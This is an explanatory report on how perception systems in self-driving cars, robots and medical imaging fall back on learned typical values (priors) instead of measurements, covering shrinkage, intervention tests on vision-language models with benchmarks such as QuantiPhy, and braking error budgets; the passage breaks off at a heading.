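# Safety risks of perception errors when autonomous vehicles, household robots and medical imaging systems rely on learned physical priors

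## How a typical value takes the place of a measurement

Self-driving cars, household robots and programs that analyse medical scans turn sensor data into physical quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the speed of a bicycle, the weight of a carton or the width of a tumour. Often the data fit more than one answer. A photograph of a van, for example, could equally well show a full-size van across the street or a toy van on the windowsill. A perception system built on machine learning still has to output a number, so it relies on values that were typical in its training data. A model's *learned physical prior* is what it has learned from that data about the usual sizes, speeds, weights and behaviour of things. The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means what one assumes about a quantity before looking at the evidence.

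Using a typical value in place of a measurement works for ordinary objects, often very well. It fails for *atypical cases*, which are objects or events whose true value is far from what is usual for their category, such as an e-bike moving at twice the speed of other bicycles. A *typical-value error* occurs when the estimate follows the prior even though the object is unusual.

Such an error can make a car brake too late or pull out in front of someone. A household robot that sets its grip for an object's usual weight can crush the object, drop it or hurt someone nearby. In medical imaging, a wrong size estimate for a tumour or blood vessel can lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

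### Direct and inferred quantities

Some sensors measure distance or speed directly, using arithmetic that is the same for every kind of object. Lidar, a laser scanner, times a pulse of light out and back, and a round trip of 200 nanoseconds corresponds to 30 metres. Radar also measures speed from the Doppler shift, the change of frequency that relative motion causes in a returning wave. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that detects moving objects from raw radar data, gives the relation as speed = wavelength × frequency shift / 2. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, an object approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the echo by about 5,100 Hz.

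Even Doppler radar directly measures only part of an object's velocity, the radial speed along the line between radar and object. A cyclist who crosses at a right angle in front of a waiting car has a radial speed near zero, however fast they ride. Shifrin, Tabrikian and Bilik (2025) explain in *Tangential Velocity Estimation Using Near-Field Automotive Radar Model* that conventional car radars cannot estimate the sideways part at all. Systems usually recover it by tracking the object for a while, which takes time. Camera and lidar pipelines normally get all their speeds from changes between successive frames, and Fang and colleagues note that this goes wrong when something blocks the view or the software matches the wrong points.

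Force values are also a mix of measurements and estimates. According to *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026), force-torque sensors on a robot give accurate readings but need mounting, wiring and calibration. Other methods estimate contact force from camera images instead. One popular design puts a small camera behind a soft gel pad in the fingertip and computes force from how the gel deforms. *ControlTac* (2025) points out that identical forces can produce entirely different deformations, depending on the shape and pose of the contact. A value labelled "fingertip force" in a robot's data stream may therefore be measured or inferred, and a reader can't tell which from the label.

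One can tell a measurement from a typical value by asking whether the number would change if the object were unusual but looked the same. If a closed milk carton were filled with sand, a load cell's reading would change when the gripper lifted the carton, but a weight that a model inferred from a picture would not. A speed computed from two lidar positions and a clock also counts as a measurement by this test, although no sensor measured it directly.

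### Scale ambiguity

A single camera image cannot distinguish a small near object from a large far one without further information. This is *scale ambiguity*, and one formula contains it:

distance = focal length × real height / image height

The distance is in metres when the focal length and image height are in pixels and the real height is in metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person who fills 60 pixels from head to foot is 30 m away if they are an adult 1.80 m tall, but 20 m away if they are a child 1.20 m tall. A system that assumes a height of 1.80 m therefore places the child 10 m too far away.

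To supply the real height, Casser, Pirk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth and Ego-motion Learning with Structure and Semantics*, gave their network one height per object category, which it adjusted during training. Each of these heights is a simple learned physical prior. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, describe a second formula that doesn't use the object's size: distance = focal length × camera height / vertical image position, where the position is measured at the point where the object touches the ground. This formula requires a flat road and a known camera angle. The one network they examined relied mainly on this vertical position and ignored the apparent size of cars. Stereo vision, which uses two cameras a known distance apart, avoids the ambiguity between size and distance, but *MonStereo* (2020) notes that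 its error grows with the square of the distance.

Each of these methods uses one length from outside the image: the height of a person, the height of the camera above the road, or the gap between two lenses. The estimated distance can be no more accurate than that length.

Speed estimates have the same problem. Casser and colleagues observe that the same movement in a video fits a distant object with a large motion and a close one with a small motion. A car driving ahead at the camera's speed shows no apparent motion, and earlier networks that learned from single-camera video often placed such cars infinitely far away. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. The test starts from the same fact, that video gives sizes and speeds only in pixels until one known real value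 fixes the scale.

In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent depth models on 4,406 everyday images. They ran seven of the models both with and without the true camera settings, for 18 evaluations in total. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Even the best evaluation failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the model got the shape of the scene right and only its scale wrong. They illustrate why scale is hard to judge with a photograph of a blank wall, which could be one metre away or five.

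It is less clear which prior these models fall back on. Jiang and colleagues compared paired images of a table with and without objects on it. Adding objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 models, as one would expect if familiar sizes set the scale, though objects also add texture and edges. Noor and Arifin (2026) found evidence against this explanation in *Zoom In, Scale Out*. They enlarged the middle of a photograph, as a longer lens would, which changed no true distance. Many models then estimated that the scene was closer, and their estimates for people and cars shifted at least as much as those for walls and floors. A familiar object is little help if the focal length in the formula is itself a guess. Assessors should probably not assume that such a system's prior concerns object sizes, since it may equally concern cameras or roads.

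### Shrinkage

So far the image has supplied no information about scale at all. More commonly there is some evidence, but noisy evidence, and then the estimate lands between the evidence and the usual value. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. In the simplest case, with bell-shaped distributions for both the prior and the noise:

estimate = w × measurement + (1 − w) × typical value

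w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The weight w runs from 0 (ignore the measurement) to 1 (ignore the prior).

In an invented example, cyclists in the training data typically ride at 18 km/h, with a standard deviation of 4 km/h. A fast e-bike approaches, and the system measures its speed as 40 km/h, with a noise standard deviation of 8 km/h. The prior variance is 16 and the noise variance is 64, so the measurement's weight is w = 16/80 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 18 = 22.4 km/h. If the bike is travelling at 40 km/h, this estimate is 17.6 km/h too low. With a better sensor, whose noise standard deviation is 2 km/h, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 35.6 km/h. The prior therefore has the most influence where the evidence is poorest, for instance at long range or in the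 dark.

Under these assumptions, the formula minimizes the expected squared error, so it is not a design flaw. Noor and Arifin explain this for the parallel case of focal lengths. If the training data contain no e-bikes, nearly all the examples with a measurement of 40 are ordinary cyclists who were riding somewhat fast and whose measured speed was raised further by a large noise error. Their true speeds average 22.4, so training rewards the network for answering 22.4, and no engineer has to write the formula into it.

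Comparing the errors from three ways of answering shows how strong the incentive is. The errors are root-mean-square values in km/h, and every e-bike travels at exactly 40 km/h.

| Answer | Ordinary cyclists | E-bikes | Mixed traffic, 1% e-bikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw measurement | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| The shrunk estimate | 3.6 | 17.7 | 4.0 |
| Always "18 km/h" | 4.0 | 22.0 | 4.5 |

For ordinary cyclists, the raw measurement is less accurate than always answering 18 without using the sensor. In the mixed traffic, the shrunk estimate still has half the average error of the raw measurement, although it is dangerously wrong about every e-bike. A developer who compares models by average error will therefore pick the shrunk estimate unless e-bikes make up more than about 17% of the traffic.

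More varied training data help only partly. Suppose one rider in twenty is on an e-bike, and e-bike speeds average 40 km/h with the same spread of 4 km/h. A reading of 40 km/h is now about as likely to come from an e-bike as from a misread ordinary bicycle, and the estimate with the lowest squared error rises to about 31.6 km/h. Few riders of either kind travel at that speed. An accurate output would give two candidate speeds, which a single number cannot do.

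Real models also shrink their estimates toward typical values. Noor and Arifin tested how three depth models changed their focal length estimates under a threefold zoom. The estimates should have tripled, but they grew by a factor of only 1.63 to 2.05 because they stayed close to the focal lengths of the cameras in the training data. These results call for some caution because the paper is a preprint, and its authors disclose that AI agents wrote and ran the experiment code while the authors checked the results. The derivation, though, uses standard statistics, and a reader can check it by hand.

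### The case for priors

A safe system should still use priors. In the example above, removing the prior more than doubles the error on ordinary cyclists, who are most of the people on the road. A car whose speed estimates fluctuate by 8 km/h brakes unnecessarily and misjudges ordinary gaps.

*MonoLoco* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2019) examines the error in locating pedestrians with a single camera when each is assumed to be of average height. The error is distance × |1 − average height / true height|. European men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, both with a standard deviation of around 7 cm. The resulting error is modest, about one metre for a pedestrian 20 metres away, according to *Perceiving Humans* (2020). Both papers conclude that the ambiguity does not rule out useful localization. This prior works well for the adults it describes, but for a child 1.20 m tall, the same formula with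 an average height of 171.5 cm gives an error of 8.6 metres at 20 metres.

Several weak priors can also correct one another. *UniMetric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds scale to models that reconstruct the shape of a scene from video but not reliably its size in metres. It uses a VLM to estimate plausible height ranges for the cars, doors and people in view, then looks for one scale that fits them all. This cut the average depth error of nine models by 54.2%. In a controlled study with exact relative heights, scale estimates from a single object were off by 4.5% to 7.2% on average, compared with 1.1% to 2.2% for estimates from up to fifty observations per sequence.

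The proof that averaging helps assumes that the errors have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated. Neither condition holds in a car park full of unusually small vehicles, because every assumed height is too large. Averaging over more vehicles then increases confidence in the estimate without making it more accurate.

Sometimes a system has to use a typical value because it has no measurement. *Any to Full* (2026) describes scale ambiguity as fundamentally unsolved without reliable metric measurements, and *DfD-GS* (2026) says that absolute depth from one ordinary image comes largely from learned priors. Similarly, a robot picking up a closed carton has to set an initial grip force before it can measure the weight. Safety depends on whether the rest of the system can distinguish the assumed value from a measured one.

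The parts of the system that receive an estimate of 22.4 km/h usually cannot tell whether it came from a Doppler shift or from the speed of an average cyclist, and they may treat it as evidence. Suppose a second module takes the 22.4 km/h as a fresh measurement with a noise of 8 km/h and applies the same prior again. Its result is 18.9 km/h, which barely reflects the e-bike's higher speed. Reporting an uncertainty with the estimate does not necessarily help. Under the assumptions of the example, the correct margin for the first estimate is ±3.6 km/h, which has good *calibration* for ordinary cyclists (it agrees with the errors the system actually makes) but is far too narrow for the e-bike.

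### Three errors that look alike

Suppose a car turns across that e-bike's path and forces the rider to brake hard. "The system misjudged the cyclist" could describe three different faults.

The sensor may have delivered a wrong measurement. Radar can record speeds only within a certain interval, and a speed outside it wraps round to a false value. If the interval runs from −15 to +15 metres per second, an object approaching at 20 metres per second appears to recede at 10. The physics of this error are known and do not depend on how bicycles usually move, so engineers can correct it by design. The *RaMOD* system, for example, includes a component that recognises wrapped readings, with 99.87% accuracy on its developers' own dataset.

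Alternatively, the measurement may have been noisy or missing, and the system used a typical value as its estimate. In this case the component does what its training rewarded and passes tests on ordinary traffic, and inspecting the sensor will reveal no defect. Another source of evidence about this particular bicycle would have exposed the error at the time.

The third possibility is that position and speed were both correct, but the system used typical behaviour as its prediction. Most cyclists slow down at that junction, and the system predicted that this one would too. Better sensing would not have prevented the error, because no sensor could have measured what the rider was about to do. The planner therefore has to leave room for the possibility that a rider will not slow down.

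An estimate and a prediction can both be wrong in the same event, and when they are, they tend to err in the same direction. If the e-bike is 30 metres from the crossing point and its speed is estimated at 22.4 km/h, it is expected to arrive in 4.8 seconds, or later if the system also predicts that the rider will slow down. If the bike is actually travelling at 40 km/h, it arrives in 2.7 seconds.

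## Testing whether a model measures or guesses

The cyclist example showed that a low average error does not prove that a system measures anything. To find out where an estimate comes from, a tester has to run an *intervention test*, which means changing or removing one input and checking whether the estimate changes as it should.

A tester can first remove the image or video, then rescale a reference value that the system receives, then change the object's apparent size or surroundings, and finally substitute atypical objects. This order runs roughly from least to most effort, since the first three steps need only edited files, while the last usually needs new recordings. The result without an image also serves as a baseline for interpreting the later steps.

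Most of the results below concern general-purpose VLMs, whose prompts anyone can edit. Many come from QuantiPhy, the video test mentioned earlier.

### The QuantiPhy benchmark

QuantiPhy contains 569 videos and 3,355 questions. Each question combines a fixed-camera clip, typically two to three seconds long, with text that gives one true size, speed or acceleration, such as the length of a car. The model has to estimate another quantity, such as the car's speed at a given moment. The clips come from computer simulations, laboratory recordings and the internet, and their subjects range from blood cells to galaxies.

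The intended calculation has two steps:

scale = real value of the reference / its value in pixels

answer = scale × value of the target in pixels

In one example from Li and colleagues, a yellow car is 5.67 m long and fills 135 pixels, so one pixel is 4.2 cm. The car is 58 pixels wide, so its calculated width is 2.44 m, compared with a true width of 2.43 m. This calculation works when everything stays at the same distance from the camera (2D motion in the benchmark). For motion towards or away from the camera (3D motion), the prompt also includes distances from the camera.

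The score is *mean relative accuracy* (MRA). For one answer it is

MRA = (number of thresholds θ for which |answer − truth| / |truth| < 1 − θ) / 10

with θ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 and 0.95. In other words, an answer earns a tenth of a point for each of ten tolerances that it meets, from 90% down to 5%. An answer that is 26% too low earns 0.7, one that is half the true value earns 0.4, and one that is twice the true value earns nothing. The supplement and the project page by Li and colleagues list thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 instead. However, the supplement awards 0.7 to an answer of 1.8 m for the 2.43 m width, which fits the formula above. The other list would give 0.5.

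The scores below range from 0 to 100. A score of 50 could mean that every answer is 45% off, or that half the answers are perfect and the other half worthless. These error patterns pose very different risks for a car or a robot, so an assessor should ask for the distribution and direction of errors as well as the score.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models, six proprietary and 15 open-weight (with publicly available parameters). ChatGPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 53.1, followed by Gemini-2.5 Pro with 49.6. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 46.0, and the weakest model scored 12.5. Survey participants, who watched 18 videos, scored 55.6. This is not an upper limit, because they had to judge by eye, whereas a program can count pixels.

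*AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, quotes one of the paper's co-authors as saying that even the best models "rarely perform better than chance" on distances, orientations and sizes in 2D videos. The paper's scores do not support this. Unlike a multiple-choice question, an open numerical question has no fixed chance level, and the paper reports none. A program that picked random numbers between a millimetre and a kilometre would score close to zero. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 46.3 and 56.2 on the two 2D categories, close to the human scores of 50.0 and 59.1. The benchmark also has no questions about orientation.

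### Removing the image or video

Without an image, a system that measures should report that it has no estimate. If the test forces it to answer, its accuracy should drop to that of an informed guess. A system that was already guessing loses little or no accuracy. The baseline should therefore be a good guess from the text alone, which can score well above zero.

Li and colleagues ran this test and two others, described later, on 161 of the 2D questions. The table gives the scores of seven models.

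| Model | Video and true reference | No video | Altered reference | Step-by-step prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 23.1 |

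Li and colleagues call the losses without video modest and conclude that many VLMs act more like guessers than measurers. That description fits Grok 4.1, which lost 3.2 points, but it is too strong for ChatGPT-5.1, which lost 17.1 points, or 30% of its score. Without the video, the text still contained one true fact about the scene, and a model told that a car is 5.67 m long can guess that it is probably about two metres wide. A good score without video therefore shows that the questions are guessable, but the model may still have measured when it had the video.

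The result also depends on which quantity the model estimates. Without video, ChatGPT-5.1 estimated the yellow car's width at 1.8 m, which scored 0.7. It estimated the speed at 12 m/s, which scored zero because the true speed was 5.07 m/s. Cars of a given length have similar widths, but their speeds vary widely. Removing the video is therefore a better test for speeds than for sizes, and a single average over both hides this difference.

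ChatGPT-5 scored 16.6 points higher without the video than with it. Neither measuring nor guessing explains why adding the video would lower the score, so the cause may be how the model handled video or how the test supplied it. Li and colleagues report that model interfaces were unstable and that answers varied between runs even at settings meant to make them repeatable. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, later tested eight models on 159 questions from QuantiPhy's public validation set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.2 in their test, compared with 22.8 in the original overall table. Both scores may be correct because the questions and procedures differ, but small gaps between models in either table probably mean little.

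Even the method of removing an image can change the conclusion. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight VLMs questions about single photographs, such as how tall a microwave is. Their benchmark has 10,482 questions about nine kinds of everyday object and 331 about 70 cluttered scenes, where they measured the objects with a tape. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true value.

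In the cluttered scenes, the two best VLMs each answered 30.8% of questions correctly with the photograph. ChatGPT 5.5 answered 36.9% correctly from the text alone, and one person with the photographs answered 39.3% correctly. The paper's headline claim rests on this comparison, but Meivar and colleagues did not run ChatGPT 5.5 with the photographs, so the comparison mixes the value of the image with differences in general knowledge between models. Giving the same model the photographs raised accuracy from 20.8% to 30.8% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 24.8% to 30.8% for Qwen3.5-397B. On the everyday objects, both models with images also beat the text-only ChatGPT 5.5, scoring 38.9% and 43.6% against its 32.4%.

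When the testers sent Qwen3.5-397B a plain grey picture instead of no picture, its accuracy on the cluttered scenes fell to 4.8%. The photograph raised accuracy by 26 percentage points compared with the grey picture, but by only six compared with no picture. The grey picture apparently disrupted the model as well as removing the evidence. Many dedicated perception networks cannot run without an image, so their testers need a substitute. A frame from a different scene may work better than a blank frame because it is more like normal input.

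### Rescaling the reference value

The tester keeps the video the same and multiplies the reference value by some factor. If the prompt gives the car twice its true length, a system that measures should exactly double every size and speed on the same scale, while one that guesses will give the same answers as before.

Li and colleagues used ten factors between 0.001 and 700 and report that answers stayed close to real-world magnitudes. They also write that most scores fell by 80%, but the largest fall in their table is 77%, for Phi-4-Multimodal. ChatGPT-5.1 lost 73% of its score, Gemini-2.5 Pro 51% and ChatGPT-5 13%.

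Their reading is also hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. A model that answered every original question perfectly but ignored the altered reference would earn a tenth of a point when the factor is 5 and nothing at the other nine factors, for a score of about 1 out of 100. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 15.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 34.0, so many of their answers must have shifted at least partly with the reference.

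When the prompt gave the yellow car a length of 5,670 m, ChatGPT-5.1 gave its width as 2,268 m and its speed as 9,655 m/s. The correct answers on that scale were 2,430 m and 5,070 m/s. The model's width is exactly 0.4 times the given length, so the model used that length and multiplied it by a typical ratio of width to length. Its speed was also on the altered scale, though almost twice the correct value. Li and colleagues write that the model effectively abandoned the video and the given number. The project page instead describes consistent arithmetic without a check on plausibility, which fits the numbers better.

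The more basic objection is that no car is 5,670 m long, and a sensible reader would suspect a typing error. The prompt required only a number with its unit, and an estimate even in case of doubt, so the model could not object without disobeying it. In a real vehicle, some resistance to absurd inputs is desirable, because a faulty sensor can produce them. Even the mildest factors in the test, 0.2 and 5, make the car 1.1 m or 28 m long. A safety assessor would learn more from unusual but possible values, such as an adult 1.40 m tall.

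Tan and colleagues replaced the score with a more informative measure, the *response slope*:

slope = change in log(answer) / change in log(reference)

A slope of 1 means the answer changes in proportion to the reference, and a slope of 0 means it does not change with the reference at all. Across eight models and scaling factors from 0.01 to 100, median slopes ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. GPT-5.1 had a median of 0.71, so a reference ten times larger made its answer about five times larger. This looks more like shrinkage than a failure to use the reference. MRA's pass marks obscure such partial responses. With a slope of 0.71, an answer that was originally perfect becomes 74% too low when the reference grows a hundredfold, and scores only 0.2.

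Slopes also varied widely between questions. Depending on the model, 16% to 39% of questions had a slope below 0.5. Slopes were especially low when the prompt gave a speed or an acceleration and the question was about a size. Six of the eight models had median slopes below 0.4 on those questions.

Several things can confound a rescaling test:

- **Inconsistent prompts.** If the prompt also gives distances from the camera, the tester must rescale those too. Tan and colleagues found a median slope of 0.14 for Qwen3-VL-8B when they changed only the reference on such questions, and 0.76 when they changed everything together. The 161 questions in the original test involve no camera distances, so this flaw does not affect them.
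- **Gravity.** A ball that falls freely for one second drops 4.9 m, which fixes the scale of the video without any reference value. He, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SceneRuler*, use gravity in this way to measure scenes. A system that did the same would have good evidence against an altered reference.
- **Typical proportions.** An answer of 0.4 times the car's length has a perfect slope of 1, although nobody has measured the width. The tester should repeat the rescaling without the video, and should include cars with unusual proportions.
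- **Poor handling of units.** Tan and colleagues rewrote references in other units, for example 10 mm instead of 1 cm, which leaves the prompt true and gives no cause for doubt. Two models returned the same value in only 13% to 30% of cases, and 40% to 58% of the answers changed by more than a factor of two. Some failures to follow a reference may therefore come from unreliable arithmetic and have little to do with a learned physical prior.

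Tan and colleagues also tested whether the models could reason correctly about the relevant physics. They asked two models by what factor a result would change if one quantity in a simulated scene changed, such as the mass of a sliding block. The models gave the correct factor in 84% and 86% of the cases where the result depends on that quantity. They also correctly identified every case where it does not, such as the block's stopping distance, which does not depend on its mass. But when the models were asked for the new stopping distance or similar results in metres, they changed their answers by more than 10% in 77% and 95% of the cases where nothing should have changed. Correct statements about physics are poor evidence that a model will produce correct quantities.

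### Changing apparent size or context

When an object's distance and the camera's lens are known, enlarging the object's image can show whether a system measures size or guesses it from the object's category. A measuring system's estimate grows by the same factor as the image, while a guessing system repeats the category's usual size. If the distance is unknown, the image could equally be larger because the camera was closer, so an unchanged estimate doesn't show how the system reached it.

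Meivar and colleagues cut the object out of each photograph, placed it on a grey background, and enlarged it to 1.4 times or reduced it to 0.6 times its original size. A system that converted pixels directly into centimetres would give answers 2.33 times as large for the enlarged version as for the reduced one. None of the 12 models did this. Enlarging the object did not change any model's median answer. Reducing it lowered the typical answer of two models by 17% and 20%, and lowered the accuracy of five models by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

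The result shows that the model doesn't convert pixel size directly into an answer, but it doesn't show that the model is guessing. Editing the photograph did not change the real object, so the same answer was still correct, and the grey background had removed any clue to distance. A decisive test would keep a ruler or a measured distance in the picture and resize only the object.

Hiding an object's surroundings tests whether a model uses context to judge size. A model that works out scale from nearby objects and perspective should lose accuracy without them, while one that recognises the object and recalls a typical size should not. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 33.0% of questions correctly from the object alone and 30.7% from the full photograph, so the surroundings brought it no net benefit. Restoring a 50-pixel ring of surroundings improved accuracy for five of the 12 models, by up to 6.7 percentage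 points. Hiding the background also makes it clearer which object the question is about, which may offset a real loss of scale information.

Meivar and colleagues tested whether the models use perspective by bending the straight lines in each photograph, as a wide-angle lens does. Only one model lost accuracy both when the lines curved outwards and when they curved inwards. Eight showed no reliable change in either case. The researchers conclude that the models largely ignore the geometry of the scene. This is plausible, but the distortion was mild, so a model that used perspective might have tolerated it.

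In QuantiPhy, most models scored higher in visually complex scenes, and scores also rose with the number of moving objects. The team behind the paper has given two opposite explanations for these results. QuantiPhy suggests that tiles, windows and road markings provide a scale, and using them that way would be a form of measurement. In the Stanford HAI article, a co-author says instead that complex scenes give models more opportunity to guess.

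The slopes that Tan and colleagues measured suggest, but do not prove, that the models guess. Pooled over models, the median slope was 0.42 on internet footage and 0.93 on clips without a background. The models relied less on the given reference when the objects were easy to recognise. But an altered reference is also more implausible when the object is recognisable, so reasonably discounting the reference could produce the same pattern.

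A tester can also vary the number of video frames. More frames should make a measured speed more accurate, up to a point, because they show the object's position at more moments. In *PhySimCode* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn physics videos into simulation code, extra frames helped two open-weight models name more of the relevant quantities but did not improve their numerical estimates. The models evidently used the extra frames to recognize quantities rather than measure them. But if the original frames already show the motion clearly, even a model that measures would gain little from more frames.

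### Substituting atypical objects

The test closest to the actual hazard compares a system's errors on ordinary and unusual objects. A system that measures makes errors of similar size on both, while one that guesses is wrong about an unusual object by roughly the difference between that object and the typical one.

The best test objects come in pairs that look alike but differ in the quantity of interest, such as a full-size car and a half-size replica filmed next to the same measuring pole. The recording must contain enough information to tell them apart. Without the pole, even a perfect measuring system could fail because of scale ambiguity. The replica must also look like a car, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the system did not recognise it.

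The tester can plot the system's estimates for several objects of known size or speed in one category against the true values and fit a straight line. A slope near 1 indicates that the system is measuring, and a slope near 0 that it is guessing a typical value. In the cyclist example, riders at 18, 29 and 40 km/h would receive average estimates of 18, 20.2 and 22.4 km/h. The slope is 0.2, which is the weight the system gives to its sensor. The true values need to be recorded accurately, because errors in them also flatten the line and make a system that measures well appear to be guessing.

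In a related substitution, Meivar and colleagues kept the question but showed the model a different object from the same photograph. Accuracy fell reliably for eight of the 12 models, by as much as 20.3 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-235B. These eight models clearly used the image, at least to recognize the object, rather than answering from the wording of the question alone. But the finding does not show that they measured the object. They could have identified it and given its usual size, because the substituted objects were not unusual for their own categories.

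The clearest typical-value error in this material involves a simulated basketball in QuantiPhy. The ball moves on a realistic indoor court but accelerates at only 1.183 m/s² at the moment in question. ChatGPT-5.1 answered 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of gravity on Earth. It gave the speed at 1.5 seconds as 14.7 m/s, which is 9.8 × 1.5, but the ball was moving at 1.033 m/s. The prompt gave the ball's true diameter, and the video showed the motion the model needed to measure.

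The objection about absurd prompts does not apply to this case, because the text contained nothing false, but the case does require the model to accept a video that contradicts everyday physics. Li and colleagues selected this single case as an illustration, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often. Estimating the frequency would require a large set of matched ordinary and atypical objects, which none of the studies here offers.

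### Attempts to repair the problem

Li and colleagues tried to make the models measure by splitting each question into four steps: measuring the reference in pixels, working out the scale, measuring the target in pixels, and converting that measurement to real units. Three of the 21 models improved. ChatGPT-5 gained 19.5 points, Fuyu-8B 6.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.5. The other 18 got worse, and ChatGPT-5.1 fell from 56.1 to 27.7. An error in an early step carried over into the later ones. The experiment changed only the prompts and involved no training, although Stanford HAI presents the result as evidence that "AI learned best on its own".

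Meivar and colleagues trained three VLMs on the nine everyday categories using LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of adjustable parameters to an existing model. When they tested the models on the cluttered scenes, accuracy rose by 11.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B (from 6.0%), by 9.9 for LLaVA-v1.6 (from 13.6%) and by 2.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 20.8%).

Repeating the intervention tests showed where the gains came from. Qwen2.5-VL-3B became more sensitive to which object the picture showed. LLaVA-v1.6 also made better use of the object and its immediate surroundings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mainly became better at answering when the image contained little or no useful information. None began to use apparent size or perspective. All three models became more accurate, but accuracy scores alone would not have shown that they had mostly improved at recognizing objects and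 knowing their typical sizes. The experiment covered small and medium models and one light training method, so heavier training might achieve more.

Tan and colleagues' method trains a model to adjust its answers to the reference value it is given. It multiplies the model's own answer at the true scale by the rescaling factor and uses the result as the training target for the rescaled reference. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model's answer barely changed when the reference in one question grew twentyfold. After training on synthetic videos, its answers followed the reference closely on new simulated videos, and its accuracy across scales also improved on QuantiPhy.

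However, the training target includes any error in the original answer. If the model first guessed the car's width from typical proportions, it learns to rescale that guess accurately. An assessor who runs the rescaling test will find a slope near 1 and could wrongly conclude that the model measures the width. Developers should therefore disclose whether they also used an intervention test in training. If they did, the assessor should give more weight to results on atypical objects.

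*SceneRuler* uses a separate fitting procedure, rather than the VLM, to measure objects. The VLM lists the objects in a video and each one's type of motion, such as rolling or free fall. The fitting procedure then calculates sizes and speeds from the objects' outlines in every frame and marks whether the evidence determines each quantity. On QuantiPhy's validation questions, the system reached an MRA of 70.9, compared with 62.4 for the strongest alternative that He and colleagues tested.

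The marking is arguably more useful for safety than the higher score. The reconstruction determined the requested quantity in only 47 of 158 questions, and the final answers to those questions scored 78.1. The system still answered the other 111, but it recorded that the reconstruction did not support an answer, so a user could treat those answers as guesses. The fit may use common sizes as weak evidence, so even a "determined" quantity may depend partly on learned priors.

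These figures are newer than those on the public leaderboard, where the latest models in June 2026 dated from late 2025. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, included a QuantiPhy Challenge among its competitions. According to QuantiPhy (2026), the competition's website, the organisers have verified the winners of an open track and a track for open-weight models, and the winning teams are due to present their methods at a workshop on 11 and 12 December 2026. The revised test has 3,289 questions and 568 videos. Both tracks rank entries by MRA alone, so a team can win with a model that guesses from better typical values. A high rank should not count as evidence that a model measures unless the team also publishes intervention tests.

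### From general VLMs to systems with range sensors

None of these experiments tested a perception system with lidar, radar or another range sensor. The models worked from ordinary pictures and received distances, if at all, as text. The QuantiPhy clips show rigid objects from a stationary camera, which is simpler than the view from a car or a robot. The failure rates above are therefore not estimates for deployed systems, whose rates could be higher or lower.

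A dedicated system is likely to perform better because its camera is usually calibrated and its lidar measures distances directly. Training on such data directly rewards the network for using it. The network is also unlikely to confuse millimetres with centimetres, since it does not read its inputs as text.

On the other hand, the rescaling experiments show that a model can receive a correct number and still give it too little weight, so a vehicle's final estimate may not follow its range sensor. Shrinkage can affect these systems too, especially where lidar points are few or radar returns are weak. If the range sensor fails, the camera system is left with the same ambiguity as a VLM. Some systems also use a VLM as a component, as the *UniMetric* method described earlier does for object heights, and the VLM's errors can then enter the system directly.

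The test procedure transfers to other systems better than the numerical results do. An engineer could take a recorded drive in which a van is 30 m away, move the van's lidar points back to 36 m, and leave the camera image unchanged. A system that follows the lidar would report 36 m, while one that judges distance from the usual size of a van would stay near 30 m. An estimate of 33 m would mean that the lidar has about half the influence.

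The edited scene is almost consistent, since a van 20% larger fills the same part of the image from 36 m. But on a flat road, its wheels would touch the ground at a different height in the image. A system that uses this contact point has real evidence that the van is 30 m away, just as a system that uses gravity has evidence against an altered reference. The system might also reject the lidar points as a sensor fault, which could be correct. A simulator can avoid the conflict by changing all the sensor data together, but its results then depend on how well it imitates real sensors. A physical target of unusual size also avoids the conflict, because every sensor records the same object. Failure rates for particular uses have to come from tests on the systems themselves, such as distance tests in traffic scenes, the MedVision benchmark for medical images and grasp trials with robots.

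## Judging distance and speed errors in driving

How accurate a car's perception has to be depends on what the car does with the estimate. An *error budget* is the largest error in an estimate that still leaves the resulting action safe. For emergency braking, it follows from the distance a car needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

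### An error budget for braking

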